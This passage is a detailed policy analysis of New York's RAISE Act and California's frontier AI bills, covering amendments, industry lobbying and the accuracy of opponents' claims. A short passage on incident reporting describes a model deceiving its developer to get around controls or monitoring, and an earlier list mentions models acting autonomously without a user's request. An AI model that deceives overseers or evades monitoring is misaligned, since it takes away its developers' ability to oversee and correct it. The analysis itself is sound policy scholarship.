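| Harm that a third party inflicts | Counts if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Counts only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the third party's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence, and reasonable measures could have prevented or reduced the harm |
| Maximum penalty | 5% of the computing cost of all the developer's frontier models; 15% for later violations | $10 million; $30 million for later violations |
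| Distilled models | Covered at any cost | Covered only above $5 million in computing cost |
| Ban on deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Unchanged |

Legislators lowered the maximum penalty for developers that had spent more than $200 million on training and raised it for those that had spent less. They also made the reporting rules slightly stricter. Developers would have to report incidents to the state's homeland security and emergency services division as well as the attorney general, and any known case of critical harm now counted as an incident.

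MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote in *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) that the amendments had removed two of the bill's four main requirements, audits and whistleblower protection. Bores told MultiState that his office believed state labor law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section. There is some doubt about this, because the section protected employees who warned of a danger even when their employer was obeying the law. The removal of audits was awkwardly timed for the sponsors, because Governor Newsom's expert group published its final report, which called for independent risk assessment, in the same week that the New York legislature adjourned.

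### Who answers for a stranger's misuse

If a terrorist group used a released model to make a nerve agent that killed 150 people, the passed bill would give the developer 72 hours from learning of the attack to report it. The attorney general could ask a court for a penalty of up to $10 million if the developer had violated the act, for example by deploying the model without appropriate safeguards. The act expressly created no private right to sue, so the victims' families could sue only under existing law. A developer that had followed the act's rules would owe no penalty under it for the deaths.

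Under the RAISE Act, the risk that criminals would misuse a model affected whether its developer could release it, and a developer that misjudged that risk could be penalized even if no attack happened. The bill did not make developers pay for other people's crimes, but this duty of care was the associations' best ground for treating it as more than a disclosure bill.

Some neutral accounts made this duty sound weaker than it was. MultiState described the ban as applying when a developer "determines" that a model is too dangerous, and Transformer as applying when a company's own tests find an unreasonable risk. The bill's text contains neither limit, so the attorney general could have argued that a developer should have recognized a danger its tests had missed.

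The passage on third parties works in developers' favor. Legislators put it in the definition of critical harm, so it also narrows what a developer has to guard against. A harm inflicted by someone else counts only if that person's conduct was foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities. On a literal reading, a model that might help one user in ten million make a weapon could fall outside the rule, because no particular user's attack is probable. A court might read the words more broadly, since the bill was plainly meant to cover weapons, but the wording gave developers a defense that none of the associations mentioned.

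### The joint letter of May 12

A month before the session ended, eight organizations wrote to the majority and minority leaders of both houses. They were Chamber of Progress, CCIA, SIIA, the Business Software Alliance, NetChoice, Engine, R Street and TechFreedom. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, also signed in a personal capacity. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) reported the letter the same day. Five of the eight had signed the August 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, and they gave New York much the same advice, which was to regulate specific misuses of AI instead of the models.

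In the letter, R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the groups objected first to pre-release review. They correctly cited the section requiring audits, but they also wrote that the bill could require "affirmative approval" before a developer introduced or significantly updated a model. Neither the introduced nor the passed text required such approval. The attorney general would receive the developer's protocol and could sue over a reckless release.

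On liability, the groups wrote that the bill held developers responsible for misuse by third parties, even when the misuse involved an application someone else had built on the model. Their worry had more basis in May than after June 9, because the May text had only the looser test of whether the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. But they overstated it when they compared the bill to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident on the road. The bill covered only disasters above a very high threshold and penalized developers for breaking their own duties.

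They also complained that the bill tied fines to "personnel headcount". Its only per-employee penalty was $10,000 for each employee a company retaliated against.

Their objection to the bill's reach was sounder. The introduced text did not limit the act to models with a connection to New York. Legislators later added a clause limiting it to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, but the best-known models operate everywhere, so the clause would exclude very few of them. MultiState expected the bill to create a de facto national standard.

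The groups found an inconsistency in the exemption for universities, which they described as an exemption for Empire AI, the state's research computing project. They asked why any large models should be exempt if such models are inherently dangerous. The bill did not name Empire AI, and it exempted universities only for academic research. But it contained no explanation of why a model above 10^26 operations would be safer in a university's hands. The exemption had little practical effect as long as no university was spending $100 million on training.

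The groups urged legislators to reconsider the bill but proposed no amendments. TechNet, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Tech:NYC did not sign their letter. No public position on the RAISE Act has surfaced from TechNet or from the Business Council of New York State, the state's main general business lobby. This is only weak evidence that they were neutral, because New York has no equivalent of California's committee lists. The U.S. Chamber may still have lobbied on the bill separately.

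### CCIA and the clause that had gone

CCIA's own letter of June 3 concentrated on third parties and contracts. CCIA wrote that the bill required developers to "be held liable for the actions of third parties using their models", but the bill contained no such requirement. CCIA gave the example of a mechanic who modifies a car's engine so that it explodes, where the mechanic is liable and the engine maker is not. Like the engine comparison in the 2024 veto request that CCIA had signed, this example left out the precautions that would have kept a developer within the law. It also left out the harder case of an engine that its maker knows many people will modify in a deadly way.

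CCIA's second objection was to the clause on contracts. It warned that open-source developers could not operate without the license terms that normally disclaim responsibility for what users do with the software. The clause voided only contract terms that waived or shifted liability "arising from a violation of this article". A user who lost money because an open model gave bad advice would still have been bound by the license. But the clause also covered terms that would "burden" enforcement, and a cautious lawyer might have worried about how a court would treat a broad disclaimer.

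The June 9 text dropped the clause. On June 17, five days after the bill passed, CCIA (2025) asked Hochul to veto it and still objected that it would "eliminate the legal protections" that developers use to manage risk. CCIA also warned that the bill would expose developers to lawsuits over things they did not cause or intend, although the passed text created no new right for injured people to sue. Legislators had met one of CCIA's two objections in full and much of the other, but the veto request mentioned neither change.

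### Vague standards and required speech

The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) is dated June 9, the day of the final text, but addresses the June 3 version. The association objected that the definition of critical harm would force developers to predict "every hypothetical downstream use". Under the bill, developers had to consider only uses that could cause a catastrophe, a much smaller task, though still a difficult one for a general-purpose model.

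Its complaint about safety incidents was stronger. The bill's list of incidents included "unauthorized use of a frontier model" and a model behaving autonomously "other than at the request of a user", and developers increasingly sell models that behave autonomously. An incident counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so routine events would not qualify, but companies would have had to make that judgment within 72 hours.

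The association also argued that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards for them to apply. This argument was stronger in New York than in California that August, because the New York audits would have begun within months. If the association described the June 3 version correctly, legislators removed the audits only in the last days before the vote.

NetChoice wrote to Hochul on June 17, asking her to veto the text that had passed. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) gave five reasons: a patchwork of state laws, misplaced liability, vague standards, harm to innovation and compelled speech. He complained that developers would have to predict "reasonably foreseeable" misuses, but the bill uses those words in a passage that protects developers by excusing them from harms that were not foreseeable.

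His general point about vagueness is stronger. The bill's duties depended on words such as "reasonable", "unreasonable" and "appropriate", but it gave courts none of the guidance on these terms that SB 1047's final text had. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", which he called a common issue for many laws.

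NetChoice's speech argument was the only one specifically about disclosure. It relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case over a California law on children's online safety, in which a federal appeals court treated a requirement to report on potential harms as a regulation of speech. Hedger argued that making AI companies describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm raised the same problem. The ruling does not bind courts in New York, which is in a different federal circuit, and a description of a company's own security tests is arguably closer to ordinary product safety reporting than an opinion about harmful web design is. Unlike the liability objection, however, this argument would still apply to any amended bill that kept the publishing requirements, and it would also apply to SB 53.

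### Open models

The AI Alliance, an association that describes its members as open-source model providers, developers, academics and nonprofits, sent the legislature its own letter on June 10. The AI Alliance (2025) argued that a developer that publishes its model cannot control how others use it, and that the bill would amount to "a de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It also criticized the bill for relying on "untested concepts", such as whether a developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented a harm. This objection was more accurate than CCIA's or NetChoice's because the AI Alliance acknowledged that this limit existed and questioned whether it would work.

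Foreseeability is a long-established idea in negligence law, but courts have little experience applying it to AI models. Under the bill as passed, it also mattered whether "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols" could have prevented the harm. A court might decide that keeping an open model's weights private was such a measure, which could put the developer at fault for publishing them. A company deciding whether to publish a very capable model would have had to weigh that possibility.

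After the bill passed, the AI Alliance was less careful. It said on a campaign page that any developer spending more than $5 million on a frontier or distilled model would have duties under the act. In fact, $5 million was the minimum cost for a distilled model to count as a frontier model, and the act covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A startup making $5 million distilled models would have had to train about 20 of them to be covered.

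The page also claimed that foreign developers would be outside the law. The definitions do not distinguish by nationality, and a foreign company above the spending threshold would be covered if its model operated in New York. Smaller developers would be exempt, whether foreign or American.

Encode, an advocacy group that also sponsored SB 53, published a reply to the opponents' main arguments. It wrote that nothing in the bill was incompatible with open source, because the cybersecurity rules applied only to models within the developer's control and the bill had no provisions on derivative models. Both reasons matched the bill's text, but developers still had to test whether others could modify a model in ways that increased the risk of critical harm, and the definition of critical harm included harm enabled by a model's release. Encode also wrote that the bill "only requires developers to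 report" on their testing for severe risks, a description that left out the required safeguards and the ban on deployment.

### Investors, startups and the campaign for a veto

On May 29, a group of venture capitalists wrote to the leaders of the legislature's majorities. Thirty people and one firm signed the letter, which Empire Report published as *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). Ten of the 30 worked at Union Square Ventures, including Fred Wilson, a co-founder of Tech:NYC. Ron Conway, a prominent Silicon Valley investor, also signed.

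They asked legislators to reconsider the auditing and liability provisions, offered to help draft an alternative, and sent copies to Bores and Gounardes. Of all the opponents' letters, theirs came closest to requesting amendments. They warned that mandatory audits would create bottlenecks and give an unproven auditing industry "immense power" over product development. Legislators removed the audits within two weeks, though not necessarily because of the letter. The letter's concern that the bill would prevent "individual developers and smaller teams" from releasing open models was much weaker, since no small team would have met the spending threshold.

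Tech:NYC (2025) responded on June 18 with a statement that several bills would burden startups and keep industries such as finance, advertising and medicine from adopting AI. The statement cited no clause, and the RAISE Act gave a bank or hospital no duties for using someone else's model. The mention of advertising better fits another bill passed that month, which required advertisers to disclose their use of synthetic performers. Tech:NYC called the bills well intentioned and said it supported regulation that prioritized safety, transparency and accountability, but it did not propose any.

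The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, ran the most expensive opposition campaign that Transformer traced. Transformer reported, citing state records, that the network had contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms for work in Albany and around the state. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting supporters, running online petitions and doing community outreach. From June the network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads against the RAISE Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times. Some of its Facebook ads offered a form letter that readers could send to the governor.

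The American Innovators Network focused its case on startups. Its campaign page, *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, claimed that the $100 million threshold covered a company's spending over its entire life, including all the research behind a model, "so every startup will eventually be covered". The total did accumulate over time, but only spending on frontier models counted, and the passed text measured only the "final training run" of each one, which excluded early experiments, failed runs and ordinary research. A startup that never trained or distilled a frontier model would not approach the threshold, however long it operated.

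Its warnings about jobs were inconsistent too. The page warned that "hundreds of thousands" of New York jobs were at risk, while the ads on X that Transformer described warned of "thousands". Neither number came with a calculation. According to the AI Alliance's page, 71 percent of New York City's AI startups build applications, which weakens these warnings because the RAISE Act imposed no duties on companies that only built on other developers' models. Those startups could still suffer if developers withheld open models from the state, so only this indirect version of the startup argument fits the bill's text.

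### How the sponsors replied

When the bill passed the Senate, Gounardes (2025) compared it to rules that make carmakers install seatbelts, asking, "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" Opponents had used cars to argue against the bill, but the two comparisons are compatible. A carmaker has to meet safety standards before selling a car, but it does not pay for every crash caused by a drunk driver. The RAISE Act resembled safety standards more than liability for misuse, though car standards are much more specific.

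Senator Gounardes's New York State Senate release, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices reproduce a known biological threat. The statement is good evidence for the bill because it came from a company the bill would regulate. The release also mentioned scams run from Cambodia and surveillance in China, which the bill would hardly have affected unless they reached its threshold for critical harm.

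Bores rejected the suggestion that he had not listened to industry. He told Transformer that he had given the leading AI companies an early draft about a year before and a second one in December 2024, and that some had engaged in detail. He said others had offered no feedback and were now among the groups spending the most against the bill. He singled out "venture capital groups in California" and compared their methods to those of the tobacco and oil industries. He did not name the groups, and the American Innovators Network did not respond to Transformer's questions.

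He also argued that the companies' 2023 commitments to the White House were not enough, because some companies had since released models without publishing safety documentation. He thought government should set a "basic floor of safety" that companies could not abandon under pressure to raise money or meet a quarterly target. Bores and Gounardes agreed with the associations that a federal law would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but they did not expect Congress to pass one. Neither answered the complaint that terms such as "unreasonable risk" were too vague. Encode did, arguing that courts already apply such standards in many fields and that detailed technical rules would quickly go out of date.

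Supporters also cited a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the legislation. Few respondents are likely to have read the bill, so the result probably depended heavily on how the pollster described it.

By October, people following the bill had told Transformer that Hochul was unlikely to veto it outright after Newsom had signed SB 53, but that she might weaken it. Chamber of Progress had written to her that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale". The joint letter had contained a similar argument in May, when the bill still included audits. The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on December 9. Three days later, more than a hundred New York parents asked her to sign it as passed, in a letter that Tech Oversight (2025) posted. They described the bill as relying on transparency "rather than prescriptive mandates", and later in the letter as imposing "a basic duty of care".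 They also believed it would stop the release of a model that encouraged minors to harm themselves, though the bill's definition of critical harm did not obviously cover that.

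## The final New York law and California's audit bills, December 2025 to late 2026

The New York legislature delivered the RAISE Act to Hochul on December 9, 2025. Two days later, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported, citing people who had seen her proposal, that she had crossed out the original text and replaced it with wording nearly identical to SB 53. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused the changes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

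Three months earlier, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet had opposed SB 53 unless California amended it further. In Albany, the same text was now the mild alternative, and Bores complained that some in the industry were presenting it as the most any state should require.

### The December agreement

The talks first stalled, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer, and the legislators would not accept weakening the bill that much. The two sides eventually kept the California text as a base and added some stricter terms. Hochul signed the June bill on that understanding on December 19, eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

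In her approval memo, Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Several associations had made the same complaint. The memo then listed what the two sides had agreed, including published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office.

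It also included a concession on models that other people modify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, quoted a passage that let a developer's incident report "describe limitations" on what the developer knew if an unaffiliated third party had modified the model. This would have given CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet a small part of the full exemption for such models that they had asked California for. But the allowance does not appear in the follow-up law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Its absence may matter little, because the law asks only for a short, plain statement and lets developers amend their reports later.

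This kind of deal depends on trust because no formal rule obliges the legislature to pass the promised changes once the governor has signed, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) explained. So far, no legislature has backed out. Hochul has negotiated such changes to about one in seven bills sent to her. The Assembly passed the RAISE Act amendment on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

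The June text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was March 19. Because of the delay, its ban on releasing dangerous models and its $30 million fines seem, on a strict count, to have been in force for eight days before the amendment replaced them and moved the start date to January 1, 2027.

### What changed between the June text and the final law

The table compares the text that both houses passed in June 2025, according to New York State Senate records, with the law as amended. The last column covers requests and complaints from the associations' public letters and campaigns.

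| Subject | June 2025 | Final law | Had associations asked for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates | Partly. Opponents had complained on behalf of startups, but CCIA and TechNet had opposed a revenue test in California. |
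| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing cost | Covered only if trained with more than 10^26 operations | Yes. The AI Alliance had campaigned against the $5 million figure. |
| Release of a dangerous model | Barred if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | Yes, in substance. The ban gave their complaints about liability for misuse most of their force. |
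| Maximum penalty | $10 million; $30 million for later violations | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | In direction. Opponents had attacked the bill's penalties and liability. |
| Scale of harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | No |
| Reportable incidents | Included theft of model weights and unauthorized use, if they showed an increased risk | Mostly limited to incidents that cause death or injury | Yes. The Consumer Technology Association had called the list too broad. |
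| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, and 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | No. Hochul had proposed 15 days. |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general still sues for penalties | No |

The revenue test excludes some companies the sponsors had wanted to cover. Route Fifty cited developers that have raised billions in venture capital but sell little, and companies with lower revenue in countries such as China. Like smaller developers under SB 53, these companies would have only the lighter duties and would face no obvious fine for ignoring them.

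The June text counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, but the term now covers only making a model available to someone else. A laboratory that never released its model would therefore not even have to publish the short report that accompanies a release. Only large developers must still account for the risks of internal use.

The final law is broader than the June text in one respect, because it has no minimum training cost. The June text covered a newly trained model only if the computation cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross the 10^26 threshold and take on the basic duties.

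### The end of the release ban

The largest change was removing the ban on releasing dangerous models. As under SB 53, the attorney general can now hold a large developer only to the safety framework it wrote. A company that set a lenient threshold for dangerous capabilities, explained it honestly and applied it would probably owe no penalty if the model it released turned out to be dangerous.

The duty of care survives only in the opening findings, where the legislature says it hopes developers will take "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. No later section makes this an enforceable duty. The final text also leaves out the June clause that expressly let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Other state laws may still provide that power, because the act preserves existing remedies.

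Legislators also dropped the passage that limited a developer's responsibility for misuse by third parties. Developers need that protection less now that the law does not penalize a release just for being unreasonable. They can still argue in court that someone else was responsible for a harm, as the June text also allowed.

### Why keeping 72 hours cost the industry less than it seems

New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents looks like the sponsors' clearest victory, since California allows 15 days from discovery. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe it has.

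New York's developers will have far fewer incidents to report than under the June text. For example, they must now report theft of a model's weights only if it causes death or bodily injury, as under SB 53. Legislators also removed two reporting triggers that the Consumer Technology Association had singled out: unauthorized use of a model, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request.

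A developer must also report when a model deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. This could be the most informative part of the reporting system, since the state could learn of a failure before anyone was hurt, provided the developer detects the deception.

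### What New York added to the California text

Some of the sponsors' additions reversed gains that associations had made in Sacramento. CalChamber's coalition had persuaded California legislators to remove a requirement to describe safeguards "in specific detail". New York's law requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each risk. Hochul had proposed the softer word "approach" instead of "handle". The final law also requires developers to justify redactions in their published documents, which the June text did not. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet had opposed the same requirement in SB 53.

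Large developers must send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the new office every three months, unless the office agrees to another reasonable schedule. The three associations had called quarterly reporting unnecessary in California. They did get confidentiality, since the incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from New York's public records law and the office must protect the summaries from unauthorized access.

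The new office was the most substantial addition. It can write regulations and consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as what happened after an incident. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, described the office's authority as broad. In California, CalChamber's coalition had objected to a provision of SB 53 that would have let the attorney general redefine who was covered. New York's office has no express power to change the coverage thresholds, but it can add to what covered companies must disclose.

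Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. Large developers must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs, a charge that was in neither the June text nor California's law.

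The eight organizations' joint letter of May 2025 had wrongly warned that developers might need "affirmative approval" for a model. The final law comes somewhat closer to a licensing system, because a large developer cannot legally operate in the state without filing. It still falls well short of one, since the office cannot refuse a company that files a complete statement and pays. A developer that fails to file is fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, in addition to the unpaid charges and any other penalty. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a full year of these fines is less than 0.1 percent of revenue.

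The final law also names and fully exempts Empire AI, the state computing project that the same letter had complained about. It narrows the university exemption to academic research at accredited institutions in New York.

### How the associations reacted

On the day Hochul signed the bill, Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her and said that aligning it with California's law was "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". It argued that companies working in several states would have clearer expectations. Six months earlier it had criticized the act as one of several bills that would burden startups.

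Tech:NYC's tone did change, but less than it appears. Its June statement cited no clause, so its December statement does not show which change to the bill persuaded it. In December it praised the law's alignment with California's more than the law itself, and did not mention the 72-hour deadline, the registration requirement or the charges, where New York departs from California. A company can write one safety framework for both states, but it will need separate procedures for reporting incidents.

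The American Innovators Network, which had run the advertising campaign for a veto, also softened its position. In *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, executive director Vanessa Day wrote that the group shared the act's aim of greater transparency. She thanked Hochul for amendments that recognized the needs of "Little Tech", the network's term for startups. Her remaining complaint was that the act added to a patchwork of state rules "for small developers to navigate". But a developer that stays below 10^26 operations has no duties under either New York's act or SB 53, so the complaint makes more sense as an argument about state AI laws in general.

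The revenue test gave little new protection to the startups the network was supposed to help, because few of them would have reached the June threshold either. It mattered more to heavily funded laboratories with low revenue.

No public statement on the signing, the March amendment or the 2026 registration system has surfaced from CCIA, TechNet, Chamber of Progress or NetChoice. The lack of statements doesn't show that they accepted the law. An association has little reason to announce that it has stopped opposing a bill, and the main terms were settled before Hochul signed.

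The final law addressed much of the case CCIA and NetChoice had made in their June veto requests. With the release ban gone, almost nothing in the act fits CCIA's complaint about "sweeping liability rules." In *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, a press release about its letter, NetChoice had objected to misplaced liability and vague standards. The amendment resolved much of that objection too, though developers still have to decide what counts as a "material" contribution to a disaster.

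NetChoice argued that requiring a developer to describe its safety measures violates the First Amendment. That objection applies more strongly to the final law, which compels more speech than the June text NetChoice asked Hochul to veto. The June text required a company to publish its safety protocol. The final law requires a framework, a report with each new or substantially modified model, summaries of risk assessments and explanations of redactions.

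The sponsors presented the outcome as a win over the industry. In *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, published by Governor Kathy Hochul's office, Bores claimed that New York had defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". Gounardes told City & State that the law was the strongest in the country. The RAISE Act is stricter than California's SB 53 on the incident deadline and maximum fines, but it lacks California's whistleblower protections. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gave a more balanced account, attributing the changes to both industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules, and noting that the final text required less than the legislature had approved.

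### Registration and enforcement in 2026

The new office became the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. In September 2026 Hochul appointed Marc Gilman, its first full-time employee, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. She also said she would look for ways to build on the act.

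The state then opened an online portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would pursue companies that failed to register. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17. The Department of Financial Services had also set quarterly deadlines for the summaries of internal risk.

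Alongside the portal, Hochul launched a research center at Binghamton University, a state university, with $55 million in donations and capital. The center will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. It could give the state technical expertise that a financial regulator lacks. But the act gives neither the office nor the center a right to test unreleased models, which matter most, so the center will depend on companies' cooperation to evaluate them.

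Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta also lobbied against a New York bill that would have required every generative AI service to display a notice that its output "may be inaccurate". They warned of constitutional violations, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). The legislature passed the bill almost unanimously, but Hochul vetoed it in November 2026. Some services, including ChatGPT, already display such a warning.

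In her veto statement, Hochul wrote that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and might raise constitutional problems. She was also concerned that it would cover artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. The RAISE Act has no comparable rule. It requires AI companies to report on their own safety practices and does not regulate a model's individual answers. Still, the veto shows that a short disclosure requirement can meet serious industry opposition and fail even when it costs little, though Hochul may have reached her view independently of the lobbying.

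### Outside audits return

Neither New York text required an independent audit, although Davis Wright Tremaine told clients in December 2025 that the signed law did. Legislators had removed that requirement in June 2025. In its January 2026 account of the final law, MultiState expected safety advocates to try to add audit requirements to the New York and California laws later.

Illinois was the first state to go further than New York. Its frontier law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and combines transparency and incident reporting with independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers. Developers that operate in both states will therefore begin complying with both laws at the same time, but only Illinois will require an outside audit.

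New York may follow. In November 2026, StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) described a proposed second act that would require independent audits licensed by the state. The proposal would also give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, and could limit the computing resources they use. Regulating development would revive the dispute over regulating the technology itself, which was the CalChamber coalition's basic objection to SB 1047.

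In September 2026, a year after California legislators dropped audits from SB 53, Newsom signed two bills on outside checking, SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. This partly answers the Business Software Alliance's 2025 objection that companies had few established ways to choose an auditor, though a registry alone does not require frontier developers to hire one. Listing auditors also does not give them agreed standards, so two registered firms could still reach different verdicts on the same developer's framework.

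## Was the later opposition weaker, and why?

Less than fifteen months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California and New York both had disclosure laws for frontier developers. The associations may have fought these bills less because they minded disclosure less than liability. But whether the opposition was weaker depends on the measure, because the bills rank differently on the associations' formal positions, the number of groups that signed, the money and time they spent, and their campaign's effect on the outcome.

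### Four measures of opposition

The table compares the bills on all four. Its first two rows show what each text required. The RAISE Act has two columns because legislators passed one text in June 2025 and replaced it with a milder one in March 2026.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Take reasonable care; no release at an unreasonable risk | Publish a framework, follow it, report incidents | Publish a protocol, keep safeguards, report incidents; no release at an unreasonable risk | Publish a framework, follow it, report incidents, register |
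| Developer's exposure after a disaster | Fine and damages if it was careless | None, if it kept its own rules and reported | Fine, without damages, if the release or safeguards were at fault | None, if it kept its own rules and reported |
| Formal position | Oppose; veto requests | Five groups oppose; four oppose unless amended | Oppose; veto requests | No public opposition; one complaint about patchwork rules |
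| Organizations on record | 22 on veto requests | 9 on the committee's list | At least 11, plus 30 investors | None |
| Spending traceable to the bill | Not separable from other bills | Not separable from other bills | About $80,000 in advertising, plus part of $250,000 in lobbying contracts | None |
| Effect | Veto | Legislators narrowed the bill before the vote | Passed; the governor then demanded a rewrite | Law from January 2027 |

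Some trade associations took a milder formal position on SB 53 than on SB 1047. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet had asked for a veto of SB 1047 but asked only for changes to SB 53. Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act outright. CCIA comes closest to a controlled comparison because it took a position on each bill. On June 17, 2025, it asked Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, and on July 12 it joined the letter asking for amendments to SB 53. CCIA can't have changed much in 25 days, so the difference lay in the bills or in the politics of the two states.

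The range of groups shrank too. Of the 22 organizations that asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, only six were on the committee's list for SB 53 a year later. The sixteen missing groups included the U.S. Chamber, the National Venture Capital Association and the Los Angeles and San Diego chambers of commerce. Four others, Engine, NetChoice, R Street and TechFreedom, had signed the joint letter against the RAISE Act that May, so they had not lost interest in frontier bills. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop, because organizers recruit signatures for a veto request, while a committee list includes only groups that register a position on their own.

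The milder opposition to SB 53 still achieved a good deal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". In New York, open hostility failed to stop the bill in the legislature, but the associations later got most of what they wanted from the governor. They also gained time, because the New York law's start date moved to January 2027. According to San Francisco Public Press, this left California's law as the only one of its kind in force for at least nine more months.

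### What the lobbying records can and cannot tell

California's lobbying disclosures give total spending for a period without breaking it down by bill. CalMatters (2024), a California news site, reported that Google spent more than $10.7 million on lobbying the state in the quarter when the legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it, the most anyone had spent in a single quarter in a decade. Google paid $7 million of that to CCIA and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association for public affairs work, such as building coalitions and running grassroots campaigns.

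Not all of this should be counted as opposition to SB 1047. Route Fifty (2026) described about $10 million of Google's 2024 spending as an effort to defeat both AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism. The California Taxpayers Association signed none of the veto requests on SB 1047, so its share probably paid for a different fight. Google's spending fell by roughly two-thirds in 2025, to about $3.5 million on a mix of generative AI and technology budgets, but the journalism dispute may account for much of the drop.

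The associations' own lobbying figures also don't show how much they spent on SB 53, because they cover every bill the groups worked on. In the first half of 2025, Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported nearly $200,000 of lobbying in Sacramento, CCIA reported $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. Little of this money can have gone toward fighting SB 53, which was still a small whistleblower bill that nobody opposed during those months. TechNet also spent about $10,000 on advertisements against AB 1064, a bill on AI companions.

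New York is the only state where spending can be tied to one of these bills by name, and supporters presented that bill as a disclosure measure. The American Innovators Network's advertising and lobbying contracts account for most of that spending. The AI Alliance bought advertisements against the bill in the weeks around Hochul's decision. Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, estimated that they cost $17,000 to $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people.

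Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta had also been lobbying in the state, mainly on bills like the RAISE Act. By November, technology groups were pressing Hochul to reject the bill, after NetChoice and the American Innovators Network had failed to stop it in the legislature (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure*, 2025). Pluribus News' *Lobbying push reheats as AI bill heads to Hochul* compared the campaign to the fight over SB 1047. The available figures are too patchy to rank the three campaigns by cost, but they give no reason to think the New York campaign was half-hearted.

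### One disaster under four texts

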